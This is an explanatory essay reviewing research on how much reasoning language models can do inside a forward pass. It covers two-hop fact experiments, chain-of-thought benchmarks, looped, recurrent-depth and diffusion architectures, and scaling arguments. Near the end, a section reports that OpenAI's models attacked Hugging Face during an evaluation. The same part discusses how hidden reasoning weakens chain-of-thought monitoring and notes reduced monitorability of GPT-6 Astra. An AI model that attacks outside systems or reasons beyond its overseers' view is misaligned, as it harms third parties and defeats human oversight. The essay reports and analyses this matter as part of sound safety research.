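Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, ruled out memorised answers by inventing the facts. They trained four existing models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on statements about fictional people, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The two-hop question was where Russ's spouse was born. For 450 of the 693 invented chains, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, so that the models could learn the skill. The models were tested on the other 243, for which the training data contained only the separate facts.

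The models recalled the individual facts almost perfectly, and they could usually combine them when allowed to write out the intermediate step. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance.

Storage order can't be the whole reason. If facts landed in random layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order by luck, and the models should get about half of the questions right. Balesni and colleagues also forced the order in Llama 3 8B by training the marriages into layers 0 to 12 and the birthplaces into layers 12 to 24, and accuracy stayed at chance. They suspect the problem is how the network represents the bridge. Learning that Russ is married to Hay teaches it to produce "Hay" as an output, while learning where Hay was born teaches it to respond to "Hay" as an input, and nothing in training makes the two internal versions match. Writing the name down avoids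 this mismatch because the model then reads its own output as input.

They acknowledge that this is speculation, and their next result complicates it. They invented only the first fact, such as a fictional person's favourite programming language, and relied on pretraining for the second, such as who created that language. Llama 3 8B then answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly, compared with almost none before. It recalled the invented facts more than 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time, so combining them perfectly would have given roughly 65%. Although 20% is poor, the answers can't have appeared in the model's training text, so this is about the clearest evidence that a language model can combine two facts without writing out the steps. Accuracy also rose above zero when both invented facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt.

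Extensive training can strengthen this skill. In 2024, Wang and colleagues taught small transformers to combine facts by *grokking*, which means training on the same examples long after the model has memorised them, until it starts to generalise. Balesni and colleagues point out that this took 50 passes over artificial examples only three tokens long, and that the skill didn't carry over to unfamiliar kinds of examples. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) also reports that models can learn this skill, but only from a lot of training data.

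### The steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method for following such steps in the company's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) identifies *features*, patterns of internal activity that each represent a concept, and maps which features drive which others. For the Dallas question, the map contains an internal step that represents Texas, and the model combines it with the idea of naming a capital to reach Austin.

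They also changed that step by replacing the features for Texas with those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". The blogger ht0324, reviewing the paper, found this convincing. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a summary from the online school deeplearning.ai, describes a similar test. Given "the opposite of small is", the model should answer "large". When the researchers swapped the internal values for "antonym" with those for "synonym", it wrote "little". In both cases the model uses the internal step to reach its answer, because changing the step changes the answer as expected.

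According to Balesni and colleagues' summary of Anthropic's findings, Claude 3.5 Haiku has both genuine two-hop pathways and shortcuts that lead straight from the question to the answer. A model's score on two-hop questions can reflect both, so we can't tell from the score alone how much each contributes.

The same research found that before the model begins a line of verse, it picks out words that could rhyme at the end, and these shape how it builds the line. Predicting the next token can therefore involve working out tokens that come much later. But choosing a rhyming word takes few dependent steps, and the model then runs a forward pass for each token as it builds the line toward that word.

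### The simplest question, put to base models

These studies leave open how much pretraining does by itself. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models from scratch and tested them without post-training. The models had 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, and most were trained on 1 trillion tokens. One test was a two-hop question with every fact in the prompt. Three sentences give the birth years of three people, and three more each match another person to one of them, as in "Dee was born in the same year as Ben." The question asks for the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years scores 33.3%.

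Almost all the models scored close to what guessing would give. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, but they lost most of that advantage when Allen-Zhu added 500 tokens of background text. Yet the same transformers scored above 60% on the MMLU exam questions, where guessing gives 25%.

A lack of layers can't explain this, because these networks have 32 and the task only requires the model to find Ben's name and then Ben's year. The task also doesn't require any stored facts. Even after training on a trillion tokens of good web text, the models could not do it reliably. Allen-Zhu concludes that developers should include examples of reasoning over a given text early in pretraining, since he thinks the skill can be hard to add later.

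It is uncertain how far the result extends to the largest models. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 times as many tokens, and the leading companies' models are far larger than any of these. But the experiment does show that a model can get a good exam score without being able to do even two steps of reasoning in the forward pass.

### Longer chains

Real problems often need more than two steps. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) gave five standard tests to three open, post-trained models: Qwen-2.5 with 7 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. The tests were MMLU, GSM8K (school word problems that take two to eight steps), MATH (harder mathematics problems), ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). Each model answered every question twice, once with up to 2,048 tokens for working and once directly, with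 a limit of 32 tokens, or 64 on MATH and 256 on HumanEval.

| Test | Qwen 7B, direct | Qwen 7B, with steps | Llama 8B, direct | Llama 8B, with steps | Qwen 32B, direct | Qwen 32B, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 23.1% | 91.1% | 13.8% | 73.6% | 39.9% | 93.8% |
| MATH | 16.8% | 84.3% | 4.7% | 63.3% | 31.9% | 87.3% |
| MMLU | 74.1% | 78.7% | 68.8% | 71.3% | 82.0% | 84.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.5% | 90.5% | 82.2% | 85.5% | 94.5% | 95.2% |
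| HumanEval | 74.4% | 45.7% | 51.8% | 61.0% | 62.2% | 85.4% |

Writing out the steps adds 54 to 68 points on the two mathematics tests and at most 4.6 on MMLU and ARC. It lowered a score substantially only once, by 28.7 points for Qwen 7B on the programming tasks, and Kurtulush has no explanation for that loss. Even without written steps, the model had 256 tokens on these tasks, enough to write a whole function, so it could work things out as it went and wasn't limited to a single forward pass.

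Qwen 32B, answering directly, solved 54% of the GSM8K problems that needed two or three calculations, 18% of those that needed four to six, and one of the 14 that needed seven or more. With written steps, it solved over 90% in every group. If the longer problems were simply harder in general, accuracy with steps should have fallen too. On MATH, where Kurtulush estimated the number of steps by counting equations, direct accuracy fell from 45.5% to 15.4% as the number of steps rose, while accuracy with written steps fell only from 88.3% to 82.7%.

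(The same breakdown for the programming tasks can't be right. Its groups average about 16% for direct answers by Qwen 32B, while the overall result is 62.2%. The mathematics figures do add up.)

Kurtulush presents the study as a test of a theorem by Chen, Peng and Wu, which limits what a network with a given number of layers can compute in one pass. The limit depends on the product of the number of attention heads, their size and the numerical precision, which is 57,344 for Qwen 7B. The theorem guarantees failure at a certain task only if the prompt is longer than 57,344 raised to the power 2¹¹² tokens, a number with more than 10³⁴ digits. The test questions are a few hundred to a few thousand tokens long. Kurtulush concedes that the theorem can't apply to prompts that short and keeps it only as motivation.

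The results neither confirm the theorem nor conflict with it. Kurtulush also used it to predict that extra writing would hurt accuracy on shallow questions, which didn't happen. Accuracy didn't follow the theorem's measure of capacity either, since Llama 8B has more of it than Qwen 7B but scored lower on GSM8K. The labels Kurtulush borrows from complexity theory don't help much, because they don't establish anything about a word problem with eight steps.

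It still holds that direct answers get worse as the chain gets longer, while answers with written steps barely do. Memorised answers don't seem to explain this gap. When Kurtulush repeated the GSM8K test with new names and numbers, written steps still added 60 to 65 points. But Qwen 32B's score without steps fell from 39.9% to 30.4%, so it may have recalled some of the original answers.

### What newer models do

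Those three models date from 2024. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 more recent ones on two arithmetic tasks, with reasoning switched off and ten solved examples in the prompt. The first task was to multiply two four-digit numbers, and the second, modelled on earlier work by Ryan Greenblatt, was to evaluate an expression with five to seven nested arithmetic operations. They also repeated each test with filler tokens (the numbers from 1 to 100) before the answer. These are some of the results.

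| Model | Nested arithmetic | Nested arithmetic, with filler | Multiplication | Multiplication, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% | 91.7% | 65.7% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% | 22.8% | 92.0% | 95.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2% | 26.2% | 33.2% | 30.9% |
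| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9% | 16.0% | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |

Nested arithmetic was harder than multiplication for 12 of the 13 models, sometimes by a wide margin. Qwen3.5-397B, for example, was nearly perfect at multiplying four-digit numbers but got four out of five nested expressions wrong. This fits the difference between wide and deep problems. Multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16 single-digit products, which a network can compute in parallel and then add up. In a nested expression, the outer operations depend on the results of the inner ones, so they have to be done in sequence.

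GPT-5.5 is nearly perfect at both. If it really answered in one pass, it either carried out half a dozen dependent operations or had learned a way to avoid them, and its score challenges the view that language models can't manage more than a step or two without writing them out. But Baherwani and colleagues reached most of the models through an outside service and couldn't control how each company ran them. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 also don't let users write the start of the reply, which may have affected which answers counted. How a model is run clearly matters, since Qwen3.5-397B scored 90.6% on multiplication when the team ran it locally, instead of 99.3%. They warn against reading the table as a ranking.

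Filler gives a model more room for parallel work but no more sequential steps, yet it seems to raise scores on nested arithmetic by around ten points for the Claude models and Gemini 3 Flash. The 30-point jump for Opus 4.6 is less reliable, for the reason just given. If the extra parallel room helps, a shortage of layers wasn't the only thing limiting these models. But the benefit may not come from extra calculation. In one experiment with Qwen3-235B on multiplication, filler helped even when the researchers blocked it from using anything in the question. Baherwani and colleagues add that filler helps much less than written steps do on the same problems.

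### What larger models gain

Larger models clearly know more facts. Qwen's direct score on MMLU rises from 74.1% at 7 billion parameters to 82.0% at 32 billion, and Yang and colleagues found that size helped with recalling the bridge entity. Some of what looks like better reasoning will be recall, because a model that has stored more joined facts has fewer to work out.

Larger models also seem able to do more steps without writing them out, but not many more. Qwen's direct score on GSM8K rises from 23.1% to 39.9% over the same range, as the network grows from 28 layers to 64. The 64-layer model still gets only about half of the problems with two or three calculations right. The theoretical constructions in the previous section use far fewer layers for that many steps.

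Training is the more likely bottleneck. Deng and colleagues showed this in 2024 by training models on worked solutions and gradually removing the written steps. Baherwani and colleagues report that these models reached more than 50% direct accuracy on GSM8K, higher than any result in Kurtulush's table. The models had no extra layers, but they had been trained to do the steps without writing them out, and ordinary text provides little training of that kind.

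The results for OpenAI's two models suggest the same. Accuracy on nested arithmetic rose from 23% with GPT-5.2 to almost 100% with GPT-5.5. If OpenAI's models before GPT-6 Astra were about as deep as GPT-4, as Sheffield and colleagues think plausible, extra layers can't explain the increase. Better training could, either by teaching the model to carry out more steps with the layers it has or by teaching it shortcuts for this type of arithmetic. Nobody outside OpenAI can say which, and the difference matters because a shortcut for arithmetic wouldn't help a model plan an experiment.

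Adding layers may add fewer reasoning steps than one would expect. Biran and colleagues found that LLaMA 3 8B completes the first look-up, which identifies the bridge, at about layer 9 of 32, while LLaMA 3 70B completes it at about layer 27 of 80. The larger model has two and a half times as many layers, but it needed three times as many to complete that look-up.

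## Can the network be made deeper?

A developer could stack 800 layers instead of 80, but the model would be slow. Many chips can share the work inside one layer, so doubling a layer's width doesn't have to double the time it takes. But layer 41 can't start until layer 40 has finished. Generating a 1,000-token reply means running the whole stack 1,000 times, so the delay from each extra layer is repeated 1,000 times. The added depth would also bring little improvement in loss, the usual measure, because Kaplan and colleagues found that a network's shape has little effect on it.

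Very deep networks are also harder to train. The backward pass carries information about the error from the top layer down to the first, and over many layers that signal can fade or blow up. Developers can partly control this, but the later layers of these networks often change the output very little.

### What the later layers do

Each layer adds its output to the numbers it receives and passes on the sum. In the usual design this sum grows from layer to layer, so a late layer passes on nearly what it received, and training barely improves that layer. Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, trace the problem to the fact that most models rescale the numbers before each layer's calculation. They propose dividing each layer's rescaled input by the square root of the layer's number, which slows the growth of the sum.

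In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed the block of neighbouring layers whose output differed least from its input, then briefly trained the shortened model to repair the damage. Some open models could lose up to about half of their layers before their scores on question-answering tests collapsed. But those tests, which included MMLU, mostly measure recall, so the removed layers may still have mattered for longer reasoning.

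Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) addressed that question more directly in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* They skipped layers in existing open models, such as Llama 3.1, and measured how much the rest of the computation changed. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had much less effect than skipping one in the first half. They found no evidence that the models used more depth on questions with more steps. When they tried to predict a deep model's internal numbers from those of a shallower one, layers at the same relative depth matched best. The deep model seemed to spread the same work over more layers. This fits what Biran and colleagues saw in LLaMA 3, where the larger model took three times as many layers to complete the first look-up.

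Layers can do sequential work, though, if the training task requires it. When Merrill and Sabharwal trained small networks only on lists of permutations, each extra layer let the network handle a longer list. The waste in ordinary models probably has more to do with their training data than with any defect in late layers. Designs that add depth in cleverer ways may have the same problem.

### Running the same layers again

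A *looped transformer* applies a block of layers several times before it outputs a token. In the general form that Merrill and Sabharwal describe, a few opening layers run once, a middle block repeats, and a few closing layers run once. Their logarithmic-depth method for the permutations is a loop of this kind. Each pass through the block gives the next pass a full list of numbers for every token, so no intermediate result has to fit into a word.

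A loop saves parameters but not computation. Running 28 layers twice takes as much computation as running 56 different layers of the same size, and about as much time. A fair test therefore compares the looped network with an ordinary one that has as many separate layers as the loop has when unrolled.

Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, using language models of around a billion parameters. The looped models predicted text less well than ordinary models of equal depth, but did about as well or better on many reasoning tests. This is roughly what we would expect if a network stores facts in its parameters and needs depth to carry out reasoning steps.

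*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu et al., 2025) tested looping in a much longer training run. Its Ouro models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 7.7 trillion tokens and go through their layers up to four times. The training loss included the prediction after every loop, which teaches the network to have a usable answer at each stage. The models matched ordinary ones with up to 12 billion parameters on many tests. But four loops through 2.6 billion parameters take roughly as much arithmetic as one pass through 10 billion, so looping mostly made the models smaller. The result is only weak evidence on whether loops make better use of a fixed amount of computing.

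Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) made the number of loops adjustable, a design they call *recurrent depth*. Their model has 3.5 billion parameters and was trained on 800 billion tokens. It has two opening layers, a repeated block of four and two closing layers, so with 32 loops a token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. During training they chose the number of loops at random and, to save memory, ran the backward pass through only the last eight. Using more loops at test time raised scores on reasoning tests, sometimes by a lot, before the gains levelled off. These gains are measured against the same model with fewer loops, which is a weaker baseline than a standard network using equal compute.

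The largest test so far comes from the Chinese company Z.ai. It adapted its pretrained 750-billion-parameter model, GLM-5, to run 28 of its layers twice, according to *Z.ai представила ИИ-модель GLM-5.4* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. Z.ai says it converted a finished model because looped models trained from scratch had performed worse than ordinary transformers at equal compute. In its own controlled comparison at 30 billion parameters, the conversion brought a noticeable gain for about 10% more training compute. The company also says the new model, GLM-5.4, is comparable to models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters, citing gains mainly in mathematics, scientific reasoning and long inputs. When Z.ai launched the model in November 2026, it had not published the weights or full benchmark tables, and there were no independent results.

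### Returning the last layer's output to the first

A looped model still has to choose a token at the end of its loops, and only that token goes back to the first layer. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a token carries at most 17 bits, whereas a top-layer output of 2,048 numbers at 16 bits each holds 32,768 bits.

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) tries sending the whole output back into the model. Its method, Coconut, skips choosing a token at some steps, called *continuous thoughts*, and uses the top layer's numbers as the next input. Training begins with solutions written out in words, then replaces the written steps with continuous thoughts a few at a time. On the GSM8K word problems, GPT-2, a very small model by current standards, scored about 34% with Coconut, compared with 43% when it wrote its steps and 17%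 when it answered immediately. Coconut beat written steps, by about 97% to 78%, on an artificial logic test that rewards looking ahead before committing to a path.

Each continuous thought depends on the one before, so training with six of them takes seven forward passes in sequence. An ordinary transformer processes every position of a training text in parallel, in a single pass. Without that parallelism, pretraining on trillions of tokens would be too slow to be practical, which is the main reason such designs have stayed small.

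*Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that avoids most of that overhead. The model writes ordinary tokens, but each new input combines the latest token with the top layer's output from the previous step. The token controls how much of each number in that output gets through. During generation, this adds less than 1% to the computation of a forward pass.

The training procedure runs the whole text through the network more than once. The first pass is ordinary. For the second, the program moves each position's top-layer output one place to the right, combines it with the token there, and runs all positions in parallel again. A third pass repeats this with the second pass's outputs. Because extra passes take more compute, Wang and colleagues used ordinary training for the first 75% of the batches and added passes only near the end. They trained models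 with 1 billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens.

The table gives some of their results after instruction tuning, with the feedback switched on only while the model writes. Compute here is the number of pretraining tokens times the average number of passes. For the two programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP, the score is the share of problems the model solves in at least one of three attempts.

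| Model | Pretraining tokens | Compute | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 200 billion | 200 billion | 62.9% | 42.4% | 37.2% | 38.6% |
| Full-bandwidth | 200 billion | 256 billion | 67.9% | 45.6% | 45.1% | 39.8% |
| Standard | 400 billion | 400 billion | 68.4% | 46.4% | 44.9% | 40.3% |
| Full-bandwidth | 400 billion | 600 billion | 70.7% | 49.0% | 46.4% | 41.4% |
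| Standard | 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 70.1% | 47.4% | 50.0% | 41.9% |

No two rows have equal compute, but the smaller full-bandwidth model scores within a point of the standard 400-billion-token model on every test. It took about a quarter less compute to train, counting the later training stages, which used three passes throughout. The comparison with the last row is less reliable because that model trained with batches four times as large, which may have affected its scores, and because MATH-500 has only 500 problems, so a difference of 1.6 points could be chance. Some of the benefit comes from the training itself, since the smaller full-bandwidth model still scored 64.5% on GSM8K with the feedback switched off, ahead of the standard model's 62.9%.

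A saving of a quarter is useful, especially when text is scarce, but developers also get improvements of this kind from better data, and it isn't a jump to a new depth of reasoning. The training may explain why. With three passes, an output can influence inputs at most two positions later through the feedback channel, so nothing directly trains the model to carry an unwritten argument across hundreds of tokens. Wang and colleagues also found that after three passes over a text, further ones left the internal numbers and the loss almost unchanged. They don't know why, but it means the model isn't using a fourth pass to work out something new.

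They do report that the model often reached its answers in fewer tokens before instruction tuning and without worked examples in the prompt, which is one sign that the channel replaces written work. The effect shrank after tuning on solutions that spell out every step. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) extends the design by also passing on the outputs of individual parts of the layers, so that shallow layers at one token can use deeper results from the previous token.

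### Revising a whole passage at once

A *text diffusion model* learns to restore damaged text, and it generates by repeatedly repairing a passage that starts as random tokens. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma works on 256 tokens at a time. In each round it revises all of them in parallel, and later words can influence earlier ones, which never happens in an ordinary model because it writes from left to right. DiffusionGemma takes up to 48 rounds but usually stops after 12 to 16.

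*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) calculates DiffusionGemma's serial depth and compares it with that of Gemma 4 26B A4B, the ordinary model with the same underlying network. DiffusionGemma passes the current draft, which people can read, from one round to the next, along with a list of numbers for each position. The list blends the candidate tokens according to their probabilities. If the model gives "cat" 60% and "dog" 40%, the list is a 60:40 mixture of the numbers that represent the two words.

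If nobody can read these mixtures, then all 48 rounds count as one unbroken calculation, with a depth of up to 608,016. The figure for the ordinary model is 21,235, so DiffusionGemma is 28.6 times as deep. If people can read them, only a single round counts, and the depth is 23,571, or 1.1 times as much. (Both are rough upper bounds from an automatic tool, which gives only 13,750 for the larger Gemma 4 31B. At 12 to 16 rounds, the first ratio would fall to about a third.)

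To decide between the two, Engels and colleagues removed most of each mixture. When they kept only the eight most likely tokens at each position, or only those with a probability above 3%, DiffusionGemma did as well as before on tests of programming, mathematics and science. The tokens above 3% were mostly guesses at the final word in that position or a nearby one. These results support the lower figure and suggest that the rounds mostly settle the wording rather than carry out a long chain of hidden reasoning. The model has the extra depth but seems to make little use of it. Engels and colleagues warn that a different design, or heavy reinforcement learning on final answers, could change that.

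### How quickly the depth grows

For very long reasoning, it matters which quantity the depth grows with. Brown-Cohen and colleagues derive the growth for standard and recurrent networks, and Sheffield and colleagues derive it for loops and continuous thoughts. A *recurrent layer* keeps a running summary of the text and updates it at every token, so a result can pass from token to token but can't return to an earlier layer. The last column counts how many layers, or updates of the summary, can run in sequence without passing through readable text.

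| Design | Unwritten depth grows with | Example with 80 layers and 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Layers | 80 |
| Looped transformer, four loops | Layers × loops | 320 |
| Network with recurrent layers | Layers + tokens | 1,080 |
| Text diffusion, 48 rounds, mixtures unreadable | Layers × rounds | 3,840 |
| Continuous thoughts or full-bandwidth feedback | Layers × tokens | 80,000 |

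A standard model that writes 1,000 tokens also goes through 80,000 layers in total, and Wang and colleagues stress that their feedback doesn't increase this number. Unlike the full-bandwidth model, though, the standard model has to compress its progress into a readable token every 80 layers. For solving a problem, latent designs can therefore carry more information from one pass to the next and perhaps shorten answers, but plain written reasoning already supplies the depth.

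### What the extra depth costs

Loops and feedback both add computing time to training. They also increase memory use, because the backward pass needs the intermediate results of every loop or pass. Feedback can also be unstable. A full-bandwidth model trained with at most two passes worked well at that depth but broke down when Wang and colleagues ran it for more. Replacing 3% of the training batches with three-pass ones fixed this, and the loss stayed flat through 30 passes. They found the recipe by trial and error, and some schedules that used less compute failed.

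Feedback also complicates reinforcement learning, where the training program often has to calculate how likely the current model would have been to write an answer that an earlier version produced. A standard transformer does this for all tokens in parallel. With feedback, the exact calculation has to go token by token, because each input depends on the previous output. In a check on only four answers, three parallel passes picked the same next token as the exact calculation 99.88% of the time. Wang and colleagues have not tried any of their proposed recipes for reinforcement learning.

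The most discussed drawback is that people can't read unwritten reasoning. To catch unauthorised actions, companies monitor what a model writes as it works. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, describes a July 2026 case in which OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation. According to Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, reading the models' written reasoning was one of the few ways investigators could reconstruct what had happened.

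### Do the leading models use such designs?

Z.ai says openly that GLM-5.4 loops. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the evidence is mostly second-hand. *The Information* reported at the start of September 2026 that part of Astra's network uses recurrent depth. OpenAI's researchers complained that the report caused undue alarm. According to Kahn, they said the company had limited looping so that Astra's reasoning stays legible, which nearly confirms the report. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, promised more details of the architecture later. After the launch, Raschka (2026) still treated the design as rumour in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, and in November Sheffield and colleagues still relied on press reports and Pachocki's remarks.

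Pachocki says Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which is compatible with running a block of layers a few times. Taken at face value, his statement rules out unwritten reasoning that continues from token to token, because that would multiply the depth by hundreds or thousands. Kahn describes the method as a way to use less computing power per prompt. A loop doesn't reduce the arithmetic by itself, so any reduction would have to come from a smaller network or shorter written reasoning.

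Mint's *Caution* reports that OpenAI has acknowledged its ability to monitor Astra "decreased" from the previous model. Sheffield and colleagues say the cause is unclear, but greater depth could be a significant factor. Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder for reasons that don't depend on the architecture. Several of the critics Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also discussed the technique, according to Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*, a Turkish report that relays *The Information*'s account third-hand.

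## Does predicting the next token reward deep reasoning?

Pretraining lowers the average loss over all tokens, so a token that depends on a long deduction has the same weight as a comma. The incentive to learn deep reasoning therefore depends on how often such tokens occur and how much a correct deduction improves the prediction of each one.

### What one deduction is worth

Suppose that only one token in 10,000 depends on a deduction, and that learning to make the deduction raises the probability a model gives the right token from 4% to 80%. The loss on that token falls by ln(0.80/0.04), or about 3 nats, but the average loss over all tokens falls by only 0.0003 nats. Under the revised scaling law of Besiroglu and colleagues, enlarging a model like Chinchilla from 70 billion parameters to about 70.7 billion would lower the average loss by the same amount.

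The gain from learning a deduction is small but persistent. Early in training, a model can reduce its error more, and more easily, by learning spelling, grammar and stock phrases. As the model masters them, they leave less error to remove, while every missed deduction still adds 3 nats. For a network of 1 billion parameters trained on 20.2 billion tokens, the revised law puts the removable error at 0.71 nats, of which the missing deduction makes up 0.04%. For Chinchilla, the removable error is 0.16 nats, and the same deduction makes up 0.2%. A model can't reach the error floor without learning it. One would therefore expect such skills to come late, though the formula doesn't describe the order in which a network learns.

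The absolute numbers are less discouraging. Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens would include 140 million of these deductions, and Merrill and Sabharwal's small networks learned to compose permutations from 100 million lists. But their lists all taught one skill, whereas the 140 million deductions would be spread across proofs, bug reports, contracts and murder mysteries. That is plenty of training if practice on one kind of deduction helps with the others, but if each kind needs its own method, most kinds may get hardly any.

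### The case that prediction demands reasoning

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the best-known example in March 2023, the day after GPT-4's release, in a conversation with Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company NVIDIA. Thompson's transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), records him describing a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page the detective gathers everyone and is about to name the criminal, and the model has to predict the name. Sutskever argued that the better the model predicts that word, the better it understands the book. NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) quotes his general claim that the network learns "some representation of the process that produced the text".

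The example shows that next-token prediction rewards the deduction, but only very slightly. With eight equally plausible suspects, certainty about the culprit reduces the loss by 2.1 nats, or 0.000016 nats per token in a novel of 130,000 tokens. A model could also get part of that reduction without following the clues, by learning that the culprit is seldom the obvious suspect or by training on a review that gives away the ending. When Huang asked whether predicting words teaches reasoning, Sutskever himself thought ordinary progress would probably improve it, but said it remained to be seen how far the basic network would go. He also said that asking a model to think out loud was extremely effective.

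Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of the dangers of advanced AI, made a different argument, that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023), he imagines a web page that lists the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. To write the line "8633, 89, 97", someone picks two primes and multiplies them. To predict the 89, a model has to factor 8633. Scientists writing up an experiment report the results they got, while a model predicting the paper would have to foresee them. A predictor that got all such tokens right would be far more capable than the people who wrote them, so the objective can keep rewarding improvement beyond human ability. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, from the newsletter AGI Friday, repeats the argument.

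Yudkowsky also claims that the training task is harder than being a human, which some commenters thought was overstated. One replied that being a human also leaves room for more than human ability, since a smarter person would do better at most of what people try to do. Another conceded that we can't infer from the lowest possible loss what loss a particular system can reach, but considered this irrelevant because Yudkowsky was only describing what the objective rewards.

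The network's limits affect what pretraining can teach. If the network can't compute a token, training can't distinguish that token from noise. For example, no known method factors a product of two very large primes within a forward pass. When a web page gives such a product followed by its factors, the best a model can do is spread its probability over plausible-looking numbers, and it learns nothing about factoring. Yudkowsky notes that people craft much of the internet's text over hours or days, while GPT-4 has to predict it in however many layers it has. He uses this to show how demanding the task is, but it is also a reason to expect that training teaches least on the tokens that took people the most thought.

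### People are bad at it

Predicting text is a different skill from writing it. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people work through random web text, guessing each next token and then seeing the right one. Over 18,530 guesses, the participants averaged 29%. GPT-3 scored 56% on the same text, and GPT-Neo-125M, which has only 125 million parameters, beat every participant. Practice didn't seem to help much. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, all finished between 26% and 32%.

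Part of the gap comes from the odd way text is split into tokens. The gap shrank considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole-word tokens. In a second experiment, people judged how likely one candidate token was compared with another and did worse than the smallest version of GPT-2. That result is less reliable, because the scoring penalizes people who are bad at stating probabilities, and some players found the rules confusing.

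The finding shows that a model trained on human text can beat humans at predicting the next token. But it offers only limited support for optimism about scaling, since the models that beat humans included some that can barely write a coherent paragraph. A writer needs only one sensible continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones and gains from knowing which surnames are common or how a local newspaper formats its photo credits. A network can therefore get far below human loss on knowledge of that kind. Patel's sceptic similarly argues that models already beat people on this loss function, so the question is whether getting better at it leads to general ability.

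### Is human ability a ceiling on what the model writes?

A model that predicts text better than people do won't necessarily write better than they do. If it has learned to continue text the way its authors would, it should make their mistakes too.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with chess. They trained transformers of 50 million parameters to predict the next character in records of online games. The models were given no board, rules or information about the players' strength. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The researchers rated each model by having it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. The first two reached a rating of about 1500, well above any player in their training data.

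Whether the model can outplay the players it learned from depends on how the program picks a move from the model's probabilities. Suppose that in some position every player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise makes one of six bad moves, each 10% of the time. A model that has learned this perfectly will also play the best move 40% of the time if the program draws moves in proportion to their probabilities. Zhang and colleagues prove that, when all the experts are equally likely to have supplied the answer to any input, a model used this way can never outperform the best of them. The program can instead take the most probable move every time, or nearly every time, which researchers call using a low *temperature*. The model then plays the best move always, or nearly always. In effect, the players vote on the move, and the best one wins because their mistakes are split among six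 others.

The third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did not exceed that rating. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity in its data. A vote helps only when players make different mistakes. It can't correct an error most of them share or find a move none of them would consider.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed up with *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, which separates this kind of voting from two other ways a model might outperform its sources. They invented a large set of fictional facts, simulated "experts" who each knew some of them, and trained GPT-2 on what the experts wrote. When 100 experts each had only 20% of the facts right and made independent errors, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly.

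In practice, people often share the same errors, such as popular myths about medicine. The model can still beat every individual if people write mostly about what they know, because then doctors' sentences outnumber everyone else's on medical questions. The remaining way, combining facts from different people, matters most for reasoning. If one expert knows who Ann's employer is and another knows where that employer has its head office, a model could combine the two facts and answer a question that neither expert could. Abreu and colleagues expect this when learning to combine facts is simpler than memorising all the combinations. The two-hop experiments described earlier show that models often fail to meet this condition without writing anything down.

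Voting does help with long reasoning in one respect, by making each step more reliable. A chain of 20 steps, each correct 95% of the time, comes out right 36% of the time. If each step is correct 99.5% of the time, the chain comes out right 90% of the time. So a model that only removes human slips could carry out longer chains than the people it learned from, as long as those people wrote down the right kinds of steps.

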